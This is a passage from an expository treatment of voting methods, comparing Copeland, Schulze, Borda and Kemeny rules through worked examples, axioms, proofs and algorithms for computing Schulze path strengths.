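The order of a tied pair does not affect the Kemeny score, so Kemeny's rule does not help in choosing how many points a tie is worth. The best argument for half a point is symmetry. Half a point gives the same order as wins minus losses, so reversing every ballot reverses the ranking. If a tie is worth 0, a comes last on both these ballots and their reversals, and if it is worth 1, a comes first on both.

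The number of points awarded for a tie also affects how hard it is to rig an election. Faliszewski and colleagues considered an organiser who knows all the ballots and tries to make a favourite win by adding any number of candidates from a given list. Working out whom to add is NP-hard if a tie is worth any rational value strictly between 0 and 1, but takes polynomial time if it is worth 0 or 1.

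### Axioms that Copeland satisfies

A Condorcet winner always comes first because it has $m-1$ wins, which no other candidate can match. A Condorcet loser has no wins and always comes last. More generally, the winner always belongs to the smallest dominating set, or Smith set, the smallest group whose members all beat everyone outside it. If the group has $k$ members, each gets at least $m-k$ points from beating the outsiders. An outsider loses to all $k$ members and gets at most $m-k-1$ points from the other outsiders. Every member therefore ranks above every outsider, whatever the value of a tied contest.

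Copeland is also monotonic. If a voter moves an alternative up and changes nothing else, its pairwise results cannot get worse and no rival can gain a point. If $a$ beats $b$ and everything that $b$ beats, $a$ ranks above $b$, because it has at least one more win.

### Reinforcement and clones

Copeland fails reinforcement because the sizes of majorities matter when two groups of voters combine. Suppose that the first group has five voters:

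- two voters: A, B, C
- two voters: B, C, A
- one voter: C, A, B

In the first group, A beats B by 3 to 2, B beats C by 4 to 1 and C beats A by 3 to 2, so all three tie. A second group has three voters, with the ballots A, C, B; C, B, A; and B, A, C. Here B beats A, A beats C and C beats B, each by 2 to 1, so all three tie again. When the two groups vote together, B beats C by 5 to 3 and the other two contests are tied. If a tie earns half a point, Copeland's method ranks the candidates B, A, C.

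Such a failure can happen only if there is a tie in either group's pairwise contests or in the ranking they share. Without such ties, two groups with the same ranking also have the same majority on every pair, and combining them preserves those majorities.

Copeland also fails independence of clones, which requires that adding near-copies of an alternative not affect how the others fare. Each clone gives another win to every alternative that beats the original. In the 45-voter example, suppose every voter ranks a new alternative, C′, directly below C, and then a second clone, C″, is added directly below C′. The wins change as follows.

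| Clones added | A | B | C | D | E | C′ | C″ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 3 | – | – |
| C′ | 3 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 2 | – |
| C′ and C″ | 4 | 2 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 2 |

Adding one clone of C turns E's outright win into a three-way tie, and adding a second removes E from first place. C gains by beating its own clones. A gains by beating all three copies of C, although A is not a clone and no voter has changed how they rank A against E. The two clones also change the Kemeny ranking, in which E stays first but B drops from second place to last.

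Unlike Borda, Copeland never lets clones of a losing alternative overtake a Condorcet winner, because the Condorcet winner beats them too. The danger is limited to profiles without a Condorcet winner, but it still matters where near-copies are easy to produce. In *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory*, Lanctot, Larson and colleagues (2023) rank AI agents by treating each task as a voter. Their example of near-copies is several versions of one agent with slightly different designs or settings.

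### Rubinstein's characterisation

In 1980 the economist Ariel Rubinstein proved that, for tournaments, counting wins is the only ranking method that satisfies three axioms. Abdelmeged, Xu and colleagues (2015), in *Theory of Side-Choosing Games to Create and Disseminate Knowledge*, summarize them as follows:

- **Anonymity.** The ranking does not depend on the participants' names.
- **Positive responsiveness.** If a participant's loss becomes a win, it moves ahead of everyone who was previously level with it.
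- **Independence of irrelevant matches.** The order of two participants does not depend on matches that involve neither of them.

The third axiom is much weaker than Arrow's independence condition. It allows the order of A and B to depend on how each does against C, but not on how C does against D. Holliday finds this intuitive, and Copeland satisfies it while Kemeny does not. When one voter in the 45-voter example swapped E and C, the Kemeny ranking changed from E, B, A, D, C to A, C, E, B, D. This reversed A and B, although the swap involved neither.

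Rubinstein's theorem also limits tie-breaking, because it singles out Copeland's method with its ties included. Any rule that breaks those ties using only who beat whom must therefore violate at least one of the axioms. Counting the wins of beaten opponents violates the third, because those wins come partly from matches against others. Holliday shows that a head-to-head tie-break can fail in the same way. In an example with candidates N, E, S and W, N and E tie for the most wins and N is elected because it beat E. If the result between W and S is reversed, W joins the tie and none of the three beats both of the others. The rule then falls back on the smallest loss and elects E, so a contest between two other candidates has changed the winner from N to E. Breaking ties by smallest loss from the start avoids this, because that rule compares candidates only by their own results. It can break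 Copeland's ties without violating the third axiom because it uses margins, which are not part of a tournament.

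## The Schulze method

The Schulze method compares alternatives through chains of majority victories. If a beats x and x beats b, the chain counts in favour of a over b, even if b beats a directly. Markus Schulze proposed the method in 1997. Debian, a volunteer project that develops a widely used Linux operating system, adopted it in 2003, and the Python Software Foundation also uses it. According to Schulze, more than 200 organisations with over four million members in total were using it in October 2026.

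### Paths and their strengths

A path from $a$ to $b$ is a sequence of different alternatives that starts with $a$, ends with $b$, and in which each alternative beats the next by majority. Each of these victories is a link, and its strength here is the number of voters in the majority. A path is only as strong as its weakest link. Let $p(a,b)$ be the strength of the strongest path from $a$ to $b$, or 0 if there is none:

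$$p(a,b)=\max_{\text{paths }a=c_1,\dots,c_k=b}\;\min_{i<k}\,N(c_i,c_{i+1}).$$

The method ranks $a$ above $b$ if $p(a,b)>p(b,a)$. A direct victory is a path with one link, so if $a$ beats $b$ directly, $b$ can finish above $a$ only if there is a path from $b$ to $a$ in which every majority is larger than $a$'s majority over $b$.

The ten links in the 45-voter example, from strongest to weakest, are B over D (33), E over D (31), A over D (30), C over B (29), D over C (28), E over B (27), A over C (26), B over A (25), C over E (24) and E over A (23).

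E ranks above A because the strongest path from E to A has a strength of 25, while the strongest path from A to E has a strength of 24. E's direct victory over A has a strength of only 23, but the path E, D, C, B, A has links of 31, 28, 29 and 25, so its strength is 25. The shorter path E, B, A is equally strong. No path to A can be stronger, because only B and E beat A, with majorities of 25 and 23. Every path from A to E must end with C's 24–21 victory over E, the only contest that E loses, so the strongest of these paths, such as A, D, C, E, have a strength of 24.

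The table gives the strength of the strongest path from each row's alternative to each column's.

| | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 28 | 28 | 30 | 24 |
| B | 25 | – | 28 | 33 | 24 |
| C | 25 | 29 | – | 29 | 24 |
| D | 25 | 28 | 28 | – | 24 |
| E | 25 | 28 | 28 | 31 | – |

E has a stronger path to every other alternative than that alternative has to E. By the same comparison, A beats B, C and D, C beats B by 29 to 28, and D comes last. The Schulze ranking is therefore E, A, C, B, D. Baldwin's method and Copeland's method with ties broken by smallest loss give the same ranking, so the score gap is again 1.6%. The Kemeny ranking, E, B, A, D, C, has the same winner but orders three pairs differently.

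### Computing the strengths

Listing every path is feasible for five alternatives but not for fifty. Three nested loops find all the strengths in about $m^3$ steps:

```
for every pair of different alternatives i, j:
    p[i,j] = N(i,j) if N(i,j) > N(j,i), otherwise 0

for every alternative k:
    for every alternative i other than k:
        for every alternative j other than i and k:
            through_k = the smaller of p[i,k] and p[k,j]
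            if through_k is larger than p[i,j], set p[i,j] to through_k
```

This is a version of the Floyd–Warshall algorithm, a standard way to find shortest routes between all pairs of points in a network. It is correct because, after each round of the outer loop, `p[i,j]` is the strength of the strongest path from i to j whose intermediate stops are all among the values k has taken so far. At the start no stops are permitted, so only direct victories count. Suppose the claim holds before the round for k. A strongest path that may also stop at k either avoids k, and its strength is already in `p[i,j]`, or consists of a path from i to k followed by one from k to j. The strengths of these two parts are already in `p[i,k]` and `p[k,j]`, and the smaller is the strength of the whole path. If the two parts share a stop, cutting out the detour between its two appearances only removes links, which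 cannot weaken the path. After the last round, every alternative is a permitted stop.

In the example, the entry for A to B starts at 0 because A loses to B. If k runs through the alternatives in alphabetical order, the algorithm finds two paths in the round for C: A, C, B, which raises the entry to 26, and D, C, B, which has a strength of 28. In the round for D, it joins A's victory over D to the path D, C, B, which raises the entry for A to B to 28.

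The loop for k must be the outermost one. If it were the innermost, the program would finish with A and B before finding D's path to B, and would leave the entry at 26. Schulze emphatically warns against this mistake.

### Why the result is a ranking

Majority victories can form a cycle, so it is not obvious that comparisons between paths cannot do the same. Schulze's proof that they cannot rests on one inequality. Joining a path from $x$ to $y$ to a path from $y$ to $z$ gives a route from $x$ to $z$, so

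$$p(x,z)\geq\min\big(p(x,y),\,p(y,z)\big).$$

Suppose that $a$ ranks above $b$ and $b$ above $c$, so that $p(a,b)>p(b,a)$ and $p(b,c)>p(c,b)$. There are two cases.

If $p(a,b)\geq p(b,c)$, the inequality gives $p(a,c)\geq p(b,c)$. It also gives $p(c,b)\geq\min(p(c,a),p(a,b))$. But $p(c,b)$ is smaller than $p(b,c)$ and therefore smaller than $p(a,b)$, so the minimum must be $p(c,a)$. Hence

$$p(c,a)\leq p(c,b)<p(b,c)\leq p(a,c).$$

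If $p(a,b)<p(b,c)$, the inequality gives $p(a,c)\geq p(a,b)$ and $p(b,a)\geq\min(p(b,c),p(c,a))$. This time $p(b,a)$ is smaller than $p(b,c)$, so the minimum is again $p(c,a)$, and

$$p(c,a)\leq p(b,a)<p(a,b)\leq p(a,c).$$

In both cases $a$ ranks above $c$, so the relation is transitive. Since no alternative can rank above itself, the relation has no cycles, and at least one alternative has nothing above it.

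The proof covers strict comparisons but not ties. Csar, Lackner and Pichler (2025) describe the output as a weak order (a ranking with ties) in *Computing the Schulze Method for Large-Scale Preference Data Sets*, but one of Schulze's examples is an exception. Three voters rank a, b, c, d; two rank c, b, d, a; two rank d, a, b, c; and two rank d, b, c, a. Here a ties with both b and c, but b ranks above c, so no ranking with ties can represent the result.

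### Breaking the remaining ties

If no two links have the same strength, there is always a single winner, but candidates below the winner can still tie. Suppose that w beats x and y, that x and y both beat z, that z beats w by a smaller majority than any of these, and that x beats y by a smaller majority still. The strongest path from x to y is x, z, w, y, and the strongest path from y to x is y, z, w, x. The weakest link in both is z's victory over w, so x and y tie, and they still tie if more voters are added in the same proportions.

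Schulze breaks such ties by deleting the shared weakest link and comparing the two alternatives again, until one has the stronger path. Without z's victory over w, y has no path to x, so x's direct victory puts it ahead. If different links have equal strength, an extra ranking of the links, which a randomly chosen ballot can supply, decides which counts as stronger. Schulze proves that the completed ranking is still transitive.

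### Winning votes or margins

Strength can also mean the majority margin instead of the number of voters in the majority, known as winning votes. If every voter ranks every alternative, a majority of $w$ voters has a margin of $2w-n$, so both measures put the links in the same order and produce the same ranking. They can disagree when voters leave alternatives tied or unranked. Consider 26 voters who treat unranked alternatives as tied for last:

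- 11 voters rank only a
- 10 voters rank b, then c
- 5 voters rank only c

Here a beats b by 11 to 10, b beats c by 10 to 5, and c beats a by 15 to 11. In a three-way cycle like this, the method overrules the weakest of the three wins. The weakest is b over c if strength is measured by winning votes, which gives the ranking c, a, b, but it is a over b if strength is measured by margins, which gives b, c, a.

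Douglas Woodall's plurality criterion is a reason to use winning votes. Under this criterion, b must not win if more voters rank a first than rank b at all. With margins, b wins this election although 11 voters rank a first and only 10 rank b. This cannot happen with winning votes. Let $F$ be the number of voters who rank a first and $R$ the number who rank b, with $F>R$. At least $F$ voters prefer a to b, so a has a direct path to b with a strength of at least $F$. Every path from b starts with a victory that has at most $R$ supporters, so it is weaker than a's path to b.

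Margins match Kemeny's rule if each pair that a voter ties counts as half a disagreement. The order of the Kemeny scores then depends only on margins, and the Kemeny ranking here is also b, c, a. Margins are therefore the better choice when Schulze is a substitute for Kemeny on incomplete ballots. Schulze calls margins and ratios the most intuitive measures and bases a proposed set of statutory election rules on margins.

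### Axioms that Schulze satisfies

Like Copeland's method, Schulze's method ranks the members of the smallest dominating set above everyone else. Each member beats every outsider, so it has a direct path to each of them. No path leads from an outsider to a member, because some outsider on it would have to beat a member. A Condorcet winner is a dominating set of one, so it comes first, and by the same reasoning a Condorcet loser comes last. The argument applies to every block of a Condorcet partition, so the Schulze ranking keeps the blocks in order.

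The method is monotonic. If some voters move a up and change nothing else, no link from a becomes weaker and no link to a becomes stronger. A path that starts at a never returns to it, so it contains no link to a and cannot lose strength. A path that ends at a contains no link from a, so it cannot gain strength. Therefore, no alternative that ranked below a can overtake it.

Under reversal symmetry, reversing every ballot must also reverse the result. Reversing the ballots changes the direction of each link but not its strength, so every path from a to b becomes an equally strong path from b to a.

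Independence of clones is the Schulze method's main advantage over Borda and Copeland. Suppose a group of clones replaces an alternative d. Every clone has the same results against outsiders as d had. A path between two outsiders may now pass through several clones, but replacing everything from the first clone to the last with d gives a path that already existed and is at least as strong. The clones therefore create no stronger paths between outsiders, and the order of the outsiders stays the same. In the 45-voter example, two clones of C were enough to remove E from first place under Copeland. Under Schulze, the order of E, A, B and D stays the same however many clones of C enter, and the clones all stay between A and B.

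Schulze considers clones a greater danger in referendums than in elections for office, because writing another version of a proposal is easier than finding another plausible candidate. In 1969 a newly merged Canadian city voted on its name, with each voter choosing one option. *Thunder Bay* won with 15,870 votes against 15,302 for *Lakehead* and 8,377 for *The Lakehead*. The two *Lakehead* names together received 60% of the vote. Clones split their supporters' votes when each voter chooses one option, whereas under Borda they can help an alternative win. A clone-independent method prevents both effects.

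### Axioms that Schulze violates

The participation axiom requires that voters never get a worse result by voting than by abstaining. Hervé Moulin proved in 1988 that no method can always satisfy both this axiom and the Condorcet criterion, so the Schulze method violates participation, as do Kemeny and Copeland. Schulze gives an example with 19 voters and six alternatives in which a wins. When two more voters each cast the ballot a, e, f, c, b, d, the winner changes from a, their first choice, to d, their last.

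This happens because the two new voters strengthen a link in the middle of a path. Before they arrive, the strongest path from a to d has strength 11, and the strongest path from d to a has strength 10. The new voters rank e above f, which raises the strength of the link from e to f, and of the whole path d, e, f, a, from 10 to 12. The path a, b, c, d stays at 11 because they rank c above b, which doesn't strengthen its weakest link, from b to c. Schulze cites simulations in which the method violated participation less often than any other Condorcet method.

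Like Borda, the method also violates local independence of irrelevant alternatives. Suppose that 16 voters cast these ballots:

- six voters: X, W, Y, Z
- five voters: W, Y, Z, X
- three voters: Z, X, W, Y
- two voters: Z, W, X, Y

X beats W by 9 to 7, but W has a path to X through Z. W beats Z by 11 to 5 and Z beats X by 10 to 6, so this path has a strength of 10. The Schulze ranking is W, X, Y, Z. If Z, which is ranked last, withdraws, W loses its path to X and the ranking becomes X, W, Y.

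Adding a second group of five voters to the same 16 shows that Schulze violates reinforcement. Three of the five rank W, X, Y, Z and two rank X, W, Y, Z. The second group's majorities have no cycle, and its ranking is also W, X, Y, Z. Among all 21 voters, X beats W by 11 to 10, Z by 11 to 10 and Y by 16 to 5. X is therefore the Condorcet winner and comes first, although each group separately ranked W above X. All five new voters prefer X to Z, which reverses the first group's majority for Z over X, the last link in W's strongest path to X. Kemeny's rule satisfies reinforcement because Kemeny scores add across groups, whereas path strengths do not.

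In the first group, W ranks directly above X even though X beats W. No Kemeny ranking can contain such a pair, because swapping two neighbours changes only the disagreements about those two, so putting the majority's choice first would lower the score.

### The largest overruled majority

Schulze minimizes the size of the largest overruled majority, whereas Kemeny minimizes the total margin of all overruled majorities. Suppose the Schulze ranking puts $a$ above $b$ although $b$ beats $a$ with a majority of $s$ voters. Then there is a path from $a$ to $b$ in which every link is a majority of more than $s$ voters. This path and $b$'s victory over $a$ form a cycle in which every majority has at least $s$ voters. Any ranking must overrule at least one majority in that cycle, so no ranking can keep all its overruled majorities below $s$.

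In the 45-voter example, the Schulze ranking overrules the majorities that prefer D to C (28 voters), B to A (25) and C to E (24). The Kemeny ranking overrules those that prefer C to B (29) and C to E (24). The largest majority overruled is therefore smaller under Schulze, at 28 voters compared with 29. However, the margins of the overruled majorities add up to 19 under Schulze and only 16 under Kemeny.

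Once Schulze has to overrule a majority of a certain size, overruling many more of that size adds nothing to the maximum. Suppose that 31 voters rank a, b and a group of ten clones that everyone lists in the same order:

- 11 voters: a, b, clones
- 10 voters: b, clones, a
- 10 voters: clones, a, b

Here a beats b by 21 to 10, b beats every clone by 21 to 10, and every clone beats a by 20 to 11. The path from a through b to each clone has a strength of 21, while the clone's direct victory over a has a strength of only 20. The Schulze ranking is therefore a, b, clones. It reverses the ten clones' victories over a, each with a margin of 9, and has a Kemeny score of 310. The Kemeny ranking is b, clones, a. It reverses only a's victory over b, with a margin of 11, and scores 231, so the Schulze ranking's score is 34% higher.

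With only one clone, both methods return the ranking a, b, clone. Adding a second changes the Kemeny winner from a to b. The Schulze method does not count the clones' victories over a separately, so its winner stays the same and the score gap grows. Whether it should count them separately depends on what the alternatives are. Ten near-copies of a proposal are a poor reason to change the order of a and b, but ten independent alternatives that all beat a are real evidence against a.

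A closely related method, minimax, elects the alternative whose worst defeat is smallest. It can fail to elect a member of the smallest dominating set, and clones can change its result. Schulze designed the path method to correct these faults while departing from the minimax winner as rarely as possible. He cites simulations in which the two methods agreed in almost 99% of cases.

### Faster and distributed algorithms

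The standard algorithm takes time proportional to $nm^2$ to fill in the pairwise matrix and to $m^3$ to find the path strengths. Checking whether one given alternative wins requires only the path strengths to and from that alternative, which take time proportional to $m^2$ to compute.

Sornat, Vassilevska Williams and Xu (2021) showed in *Fine-Grained Complexity and Algorithms for the Schulze Voting Method* that finding all the winners takes only slightly longer than checking whether a given alternative wins. Given the pairwise results, their randomized algorithm finds all the winners in expected time $O(m^2\log^4 m)$. This is close to the best possible, since reading the matrix takes about $m^2$ steps. *Fast Schulze Voting Using Quickselect* (2024) explains that the algorithm avoids computing path strengths but relies on a complex data structure that tracks which alternatives can still reach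 one another as links disappear.

A complete ranking takes longer. The best bound that Sornat and colleagues report is $O(m^{2.69})$, which depends on fast matrix multiplication techniques that can be impractical. Without them, the time is again proportional to $m^3$.

For large elections, filling in the matrix can become the bottleneck. If the numbers of voters and alternatives are similar, the fastest known method also takes $O(m^{2.69})$ time. Sornat and colleagues proved that this task is equivalent to the Dominance Product problem, which is to count, for every row $i$ of a square matrix $A$ and column $j$ of a square matrix $B$, the positions $k$ where $A[i,k]\leq B[k,j]$. Filling in the matrix involves a similar comparison, because $N(a,b)$ counts the voters on whose ballots $a$'s position number is smaller than $b$'s. Nobody had found a way to solve Dominance Product in substantially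 fewer than $m^{2.5}$ steps in the 30 years before the paper. Sornat and colleagues also proved a result that makes it unlikely that an algorithm could avoid the bottleneck by finding a winner directly from the ballots.

Csar and colleagues instead divided the work among many processors. They proved that deciding whether an alternative is a Schulze winner is NL-complete, so the problem suits parallel computation. Ranked pairs is a similar method that accepts majorities from largest to smallest and skips any that would complete a cycle. Deciding whether an alternative wins under ranked pairs is P-complete, so that problem probably does not suit parallel computation.

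They tested their algorithm on Spotify's daily music charts for 2017, treating each country's chart on each day as a voter.

| Data set | Songs | Voters | Links |
|---|---|---|---|
| Europe, top 150 | 9,698 | 7,481 | 44.1 million |
| Europe, top 200 | 12,250 | 7,481 | 70.7 million |
| World, top 150 | 14,187 | 15,553 | 94.9 million |
| World, top 200 | 18,407 | 15,553 | 159.6 million |

A simple test eliminated all but 8 to 12 possible winners in each data set. A song cannot win if its heaviest defeat is stronger than its best victory, because the song that beat it most heavily has a direct path to it and every path back must start with a weaker link. With four machines using eight processor cores each, the algorithm found the winners of every data set in less than 6.5 minutes. On a single core it took between 26 and 105 minutes. The three-loop algorithm took 71, 143 and 221 minutes on the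 three smaller data sets, and Csar and colleagues stopped it after five hours on the largest.

The comparison is uneven in the new algorithm's favour, because the new algorithm finds only the winners while the three loops produce a complete ranking. Removing the winners and running the new algorithm again gives the next places, which is practical for a top ten but much less so for all 18,407 songs.

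## When the methods must agree with Kemeny

Deciding whether a given ranking is a Kemeny ranking is coNP-complete in general. But some profiles have features that are quick to check and guarantee that a fast method returns a Kemeny ranking.

### No ties and no cycles

Suppose that a profile has no tied pairs and no majority cycle. Some alternative then beats all the others. If every alternative lost to something, one could start anywhere and keep moving to an alternative that beats the current one. With finitely many alternatives, this walk would eventually revisit an earlier stop and close a cycle. Setting the unbeaten alternative aside and repeating the argument on the rest produces the majority order, the only ranking that agrees with every majority. Kemeny, Copeland and Schulze all return it:

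- Under Kemeny's rule, only the majority order overrules nothing, so it alone has the lowest score.
- Under Copeland's method, the first alternative has $m-1$ wins, the second $m-2$, and so on down to 0.
- Under Schulze's method, if $a$ beats $b$, then $a$ has a direct path to $b$. Any path from $b$ back to $a$ would complete a cycle, so there is none.

Truchon (2004) calls this property Condorcet consistency in *Aggregation of Rankings in Figure Skating*. Borda lacks it, since it returns B, A, C in the earlier five-voter profile, where the majority order is A, B, C.

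Borda does return the majority order if the margins are additive, a condition that Saari and Merlin (2000), in *A geometric examination of Kemeny's rule*, use to compare the methods. Write $\mu(a,b)$ for the margin of $a$ over $b$. Additivity means that $\mu(a,c)=\mu(a,b)+\mu(b,c)$ for any three alternatives, so if A beats B by 4 and B beats C by 6, A must beat C by 10. Each third alternative $c$ then contributes $\mu(a,c)-\mu(b,c)=\mu(a,b)$ to the difference between the margin totals of $a$ and $b$, and their own contest contributes $2\mu(a,b)$. Borda scores differ by half as much as margin totals, so

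$$\text{Borda}(a)-\text{Borda}(b)=\frac{m}{2}\,\mu(a,b),$$

and the Borda order agrees with every majority. Exact additivity is a very demanding condition, though, and the absence of cycles does not come close to guaranteeing it.

### Copeland rankings that certify themselves

When no two candidates tie head-to-head, every majority cycle forces a tie in the Copeland ranking. An untied Copeland ranking is therefore the Kemeny ranking, and a user can confirm this from the Copeland scores alone. An untied Borda or Schulze ranking can differ from the Kemeny ranking, as both do in the 45-voter example.

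Tied pairs break this guarantee. Consider four voters:

- two voters: a, b, c, d, e
- one voter: b, d, e, c, a
- one voter: e, c, d, a, b

Here a beats b, b beats each of c, d and e, c beats d, and d beats e, all by 3 to 1. The other four pairs are tied. Only the ranking a, b, c, d, e agrees with every majority, so it is the unique Kemeny ranking. With half a point for each tie, the Copeland scores are 3 for b, 2.5 for a, 2 for c, 1.5 for d and 1 for e. No two scores are equal, but Copeland's method still places b above a, because b gets a full point for beating each of c, d and e, while a gets only half a point for tying with each of them. The resulting ranking has a Kemeny score of 16, compared with 14 for the Kemeny ranking.

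The safe test is therefore whether the scores are exactly $m-1, m-2, \dots, 0$. If a tie is worth half a point, an alternative can score $m-1$ only by beating every other one. The next can then score $m-2$ only by beating all the remaining ones, and so on, so these scores rule out both tied pairs and cycles.

Schulze's method handles ties better. If the majority graph has no cycle, an alternative that beats another has a path to it, and there is no path back, even if other pairs tie. Any complete ranking that respects the Schulze result therefore agrees with every majority, so it is a Kemeny ranking. In the four-voter profile, the method returns a, b, c, d, e.

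### Condorcet partitions

Even when some alternatives form a majority cycle, parts of the ranking can still be certain. Truchon (1998) proposed the extended Condorcet criterion in *An Extension of the Condorcet Criterion and Kemeny Orders*. Under this criterion, if a majority ranks one alternative ahead of another and no majority cycle involves both, the first should finish ahead of the second. Phung and Hamel (2024) state it in terms of groups in *Optimal Majority Rules and Quantitative Condorcet Properties of Setwise Kemeny Voting Schemes*. Whenever the alternatives split into groups $I$ and $J$ such that every member of $I$ beats every member of $J$, all of $I$ must finish above all of $J$.

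Kemeny, Copeland and Schulze all satisfy this condition. As with the smallest dominating set, Copeland satisfies it because every member of $I$ has more wins than any member of $J$, and Schulze satisfies it because no path leads from $J$ back to $I$. For Kemeny, suppose a ranking places some member of $J$ above some member of $I$. On the way down from the first to the second, a member of $J$ must at some point stand directly above a member of $I$. Swapping these two neighbours lowers the Kemeny score, so the original ranking was not a Kemeny ranking.

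Each boundary in a Condorcet partition divides the alternatives into two such groups, so all three methods place the blocks in the same order and can differ only inside a block. Each method also orders a block as if the other alternatives did not exist. Copeland's method gives all members of a block the same number of points for their contests with outsiders. Under Schulze, a path that leaves a block cannot return, so outsiders cannot strengthen any path between two members. Under Kemeny, the pairs that cross between blocks add a fixed amount to the score, and Truchon showed that joining Kemeny rankings of the separate blocks gives a Kemeny ranking of the whole. Exact solvers use this to break large problems into smaller ones. Borda has no such property, since it can reverse the order of two blocks even when each has only one member.

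If no pairs are tied and no block has more than three alternatives, Schulze returns the Kemeny ranking, except possibly when majorities inside a cycle are equal. Without tied pairs, a block has either one alternative or at least three, and a block of three is a cycle. Schulze and Kemeny both overrule the smallest of the cycle's three majorities, so they agree if one is smaller than the other two. Copeland's method ties all three alternatives. With four alternatives, Schulze and Kemeny can choose different winners. In the clone example with 31 voters, two clones made b the Kemeny winner while a remained first under Schulze.

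Truchon also showed that Copeland scores are enough to find the partition. List the alternatives in Copeland order and add up the scores from the top. A block ends after the $k$th alternative exactly when the running total reaches

$$\frac{k(k-1)}{2}+k(m-k).$$

The first term is the number of points that the top $k$ alternatives share among themselves, and the second is the most they can take from the rest. They reach this total only by winning every contest against the rest.

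In the 45-voter example, the Copeland scores are 3, 2, 2, 2 and 1.

| Alternatives counted from the top | Running total | Total needed to end a block |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 4 |
| 2 | 5 | 7 |
| 3 | 7 | 9 |
| 4 | 9 | 10 |

No block ends before the last alternative, so all five form a single block. The majority graph confirms this, because E beats B, B beats A, A beats D, D beats C and C beats E, a cycle through the whole field. The partition therefore forces no agreement on any pair, and all four methods give different results:

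- Kemeny: E, B, A, D, C
- Borda: E, A, B, C, D
- Copeland: E, then A, B and C tied, then D
- Schulze: E, A, C, B, D

Changing a single ballot can end even their agreement on E. The earlier swap of E and C makes A the Kemeny winner but leaves E first under Copeland.

In 1998 the International Skating Union adopted a version of Copeland's method for figure skating that counts ties as wins and uses Borda scores to separate skaters with equal totals. Skaters with equal totals must be in the same block, so the Borda scores cannot move anyone across a block boundary. The rule can therefore differ from Kemeny only within a block. Truchon found that cycles in Olympic competitions mostly involved middle-ranked skaters rather than medal contenders. The union's previous rule, which started from each skater's median rank, did not satisfy the extended criterion.

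### Nearly unanimous pairs

Phung and Hamel show that if a share of more than $1-1/m$ of the voters rank $a$ above $b$, every Kemeny ranking does so too, even when $a$ and $b$ are in a cycle. They also report that, for even $m$, a share of $1-2/m$ is not always enough.

Borda gives the same guarantee at the same threshold. Each voter who prefers $a$ to $b$ gives $a$ at least one more point than $b$, and each voter who prefers $b$ gives $b$ at most $m-1$ more points than $a$. If the first group is more than $m-1$ times as large as the second, $a$ must finish ahead of $b$.

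Schulze also agrees with Kemeny here. If $b$ had a path to $a$ at least as strong as $a$'s victory over $b$, the path and the victory would form a cycle of at most $m$ majorities. Fewer than $n/m$ voters would disagree with each majority, so at least one voter would agree with all of them. This is impossible because a voter's ranking cannot contain a cycle.

Copeland gives no such guarantee, as a profile with five voters and four alternatives proves:

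- two voters: a, b, c, d
- two voters: c, d, a, b
- one voter: b, c, d, a

Four of the five voters rank a above b, which is more than the required 75%. But b beats c and d by 3 to 2, while a loses to both by the same margin, so b has two wins and a has only one. In the 45-voter example, the threshold is 36 voters, but the largest majority has 33.

### Young and Levenglick's theorem

These guarantees do not explain why the methods part elsewhere. Young and Levenglick (1977), in *A Consistent Extension of Condorcet's Election Principle*, published as a journal article in 1978, identified the axioms that single out Kemeny's rule. In their setting, a rule assigns to each profile a set of one or more complete rankings, with several rankings representing a tie. Kemeny's rule is the only one that satisfies all of the following:

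- **Neutrality.** The rule treats all alternatives alike.
- **Reinforcement.** If the results for two separate groups of voters have any rankings in common, the result for the combined group consists of exactly those rankings.
- **The Condorcet condition.** If $a$ beats $b$, no ranking in the result places $b$ directly above $a$. If $a$ and $b$ tie and stand next to each other in a ranking in the result, the same ranking with the two swapped is also in the result.

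Kemeny's rule satisfies the Condorcet condition because swapping two neighbours in a ranking changes only that pair's score. It satisfies reinforcement because its scores add across groups, so if the groups share any Kemeny rankings, only those have the lowest combined score.

Proving that no other rule qualifies is harder. The first step shows that a qualifying rule can use only majority margins. Suppose two groups have identical margins and a third has the opposite margins. Combining the third group with either of the others makes every pair tie, so the rule must return every ranking. By reinforcement, adding such a balanced combination to any group doesn't change that group's result. The result for all three groups together must therefore equal both the first group's result and the second's. The rest of the proof shows that such a rule must switch from one ranking to another at the same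 boundaries as Kemeny.

The theorem also settles a choice Kemeny left open, whether to minimize the total distance to the ballots or the total squared distance. In the five-voter profile, the squared version chooses B, A, C, with a total of 5 against 8 for A, B, C. That ranking is also the Borda ranking, and it violates the Condorcet condition by placing B directly above A.

Any neutral method that differs from Kemeny must therefore violate reinforcement or the Condorcet condition. Unless P = NP, every neutral polynomial-time method violates at least one of these two, because a method that satisfied all three axioms would compute Kemeny rankings, which is NP-hard. Borda satisfies reinforcement but violates the Condorcet condition.

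Earlier examples proved that Copeland and Schulze violate reinforcement. This does not follow from the theorem, because both methods also violate its Condorcet condition. They always place a Condorcet winner first, but the condition requires more than that. Copeland places b directly above a in the four-voter profile although a beats b, and Schulze places W directly above X in the earlier 16-voter example although X beats W.

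For Schulze, the deduction requires a stronger form of the theorem. Young and Levenglick replace the Condorcet condition with a weaker one that concerns only an alternative that ties pairwise with every other. If a ranking is in the result, moving such an alternative to any other position must give a ranking that is also in the result. The only neutral rules that satisfy both this condition and reinforcement are Kemeny's rule, its reverse, and the trivial rule that always returns every ranking. Schulze's method satisfies the weaker condition if its result includes every way of breaking its ties, because an alternative that ties pairwise with every other has no links, so it lies on no path and the method leaves it tied with all the others. Since Schulze's method is none of these three rules, it must violate reinforcement.

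Copeland's method violates even the weaker condition, because it gives such an alternative a score of $(m-1)/2$, in the middle of the range. Neither form of the theorem therefore applies to Copeland's method, and the proof that it violates reinforcement relies on the earlier eight-voter example.

The theorem does not use Arrow's independence of irrelevant alternatives, though some accounts wrongly list it among the axioms. Kemeny's rule violates that axiom, as the swap of E and C in the 45-voter example showed. The mistake may come from a separate result in *Condorcet's Theory of Voting* (Young, 1988), which characterizes Kemeny's rule with a weaker variant of independence.

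Another common shortcut is to replace the Condorcet condition with the requirement that a Condorcet winner come first. *Robust large-scale approximate solutions of the constrained Kemeny aggregation ranking problem* (Phung and Hamel, 2026) does this in a one-line summary. But Kemeny's rule is not the only rule that meets this requirement along with neutrality and reinforcement. Another is the rule that finds all the Kemeny rankings and keeps only those that the most voters cast as their exact ballot, which sometimes returns fewer rankings than Kemeny's rule. The Condorcet condition's clause about tied pairs excludes it.

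### First and last places under Borda

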